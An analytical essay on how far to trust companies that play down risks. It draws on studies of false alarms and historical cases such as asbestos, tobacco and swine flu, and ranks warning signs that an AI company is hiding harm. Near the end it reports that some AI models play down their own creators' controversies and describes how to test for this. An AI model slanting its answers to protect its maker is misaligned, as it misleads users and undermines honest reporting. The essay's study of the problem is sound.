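Asilomar was a false alarm that did little damage. If most alarms about new products were false, a company that played down a danger would usually be right, and there would be less reason to suspect it. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published by the EU's European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that earlier writers had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

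| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | About a third |
| The evidence was still unsettled | About a third |
| Governments never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The worst of the four false alarms was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, then stopped after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The others were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize to offset losses from a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

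Hansen and Tickner got many of their cases from writers who thought governments regulated too much. One was Steven Milloy, who had run the sound science coalition that Philip Morris created. The risks these writers called false alarms included passive smoking, the ozone hole and global warming. About a third of the listed risks were real, which is striking because a list compiled by sceptics should be full of false alarms.

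Even so, four out of 88 probably understates the rate of false alarms, because the 88 include unsettled cases. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either a real risk or a false alarm, about one in eight was a false alarm. If a third of the unsettled cases proved harmless and the rest proved real, the share would be 23 percent. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out any alarm that governments ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

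Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier paper on the same 88 cases for calling risks real without proof of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their review is reasonable evidence that people often dismiss real dangers as scares, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a new warning is to be true.

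The source of a warning may be a better guide. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 to see which warnings had proved right. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The sample is small and old, but if the pattern still holds, a published experiment on chatbot users deserves more weight than an open letter, whoever signs it.

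None of this measures lying. A hazard can be real while the company that denies it is honestly mistaken.

### How AI differs from the older cases

No loss of control over AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so an AI company that calls the risk of extinction unproven gives less cause for suspicion than a cigarette maker that said in 1969 that smoking had not been proven to cause lung cancer. But a mistaken or dishonest reassurance about extinction would be far more dangerous, because proof might come only with the catastrophe itself.

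For harms to current users, the lack of a long injury record makes the companies look worse, because they hold most of the data that could fill the gap. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology products routinely gather data about their users. Their makers are therefore more likely than an asbestos company to discover harm, and have less excuse for not knowing about it. In the closest known example, four employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that Meta had hidden research on the risks its virtual reality products posed to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

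AI could also hurt people who never use it, for instance through a cyberattack on a hospital. These people are harder to reassure because a company can't tell them that they chose the risk. They also can't take their business elsewhere, as injured customers might, which removes a commercial check on the company.

Governments want AI for economic growth and military strength, so they may not press companies for unwelcome findings. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. An official's assurance about a model deserves less trust when the official's government wants the model to succeed. But a government that fears an attack has its own reason to find out what the models can do.

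Finally, AI companies replace their models within months, so a reassuring statement can go out of date without anyone having lied, and readers should be charitable about old claims. Fast replacement also makes late exposure of internal documents much less useful. Sumner Simpson's letters about asbestos still helped injured workers forty years later, but a memo about a model's faults might matter for only a year.

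### The signs in order

Nobody has measured how often honest companies show the signs below, so their order is a judgement about how hard it would be to find an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | How much it tells | How an outsider could check | Innocent explanation to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's public claims contradict its own dated findings | Most | Court papers, leaks, whistleblowers | The finding was preliminary, or staff disagreed about it |
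| It stops staff or funded researchers from disclosing harm | A lot | Ask former staff and grant holders for their contracts | It was protecting trade secrets |
| It hides that it is paying for a message | A lot | Search official filings, and ask the group who funds it | Somebody left the name out by mistake |
| It refuses qualified researchers data on a harm that others have reported | A fair amount | Apply for the data and publish the refusal | Users' privacy |
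| It demands proof of harm but opposes reporting rules that could supply it | A fair amount | Compare its letters on particular bills | The rule was badly drafted |
| It drops a test or loosens a promise | Some | Compare successive versions of its documents | The test was poor, or the promise unworkable |
| Its own AI model plays down the company's controversies | Some | Ask several companies' models the same questions | An accident of training |
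| It funds research, lobbies, makes pledges or warns of danger | Very little | Public records | Most large companies do some of this |

The most telling sign is also the hardest to check, because checking it requires documents that companies rarely release voluntarily. The eight states suing OpenAI allege something like it, but a court has not yet decided whether they are right.

Contracts are a more practical place to look for warning signs. OpenAI's old exit agreements are a strong one because they banned all criticism of the company and were secret. Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru is harder to classify. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the company fired her for refusing to retract work on problems with large language models, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Universities could make restrictions on research much easier to check by publishing the clause in each research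 grant that covers who may approve or delay a paper.

Details can move a case up or down the list. The child safety coalition hid its sponsor from the people it was recruiting, which is worse than leaving a name off a web page. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so that change is weaker evidence than a silent one would have been.

The second-to-last sign in the table has no equivalent in the older industries, because their products couldn't answer questions about the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. Anyone can test for this by asking each company's model about every company's lawsuits and comparing the answers. A biased answer doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted it, because a model could pick up the bias from its training data. The company's response would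 be better evidence, since leaving a known bias in place through several new models would be hard to excuse as an accident.
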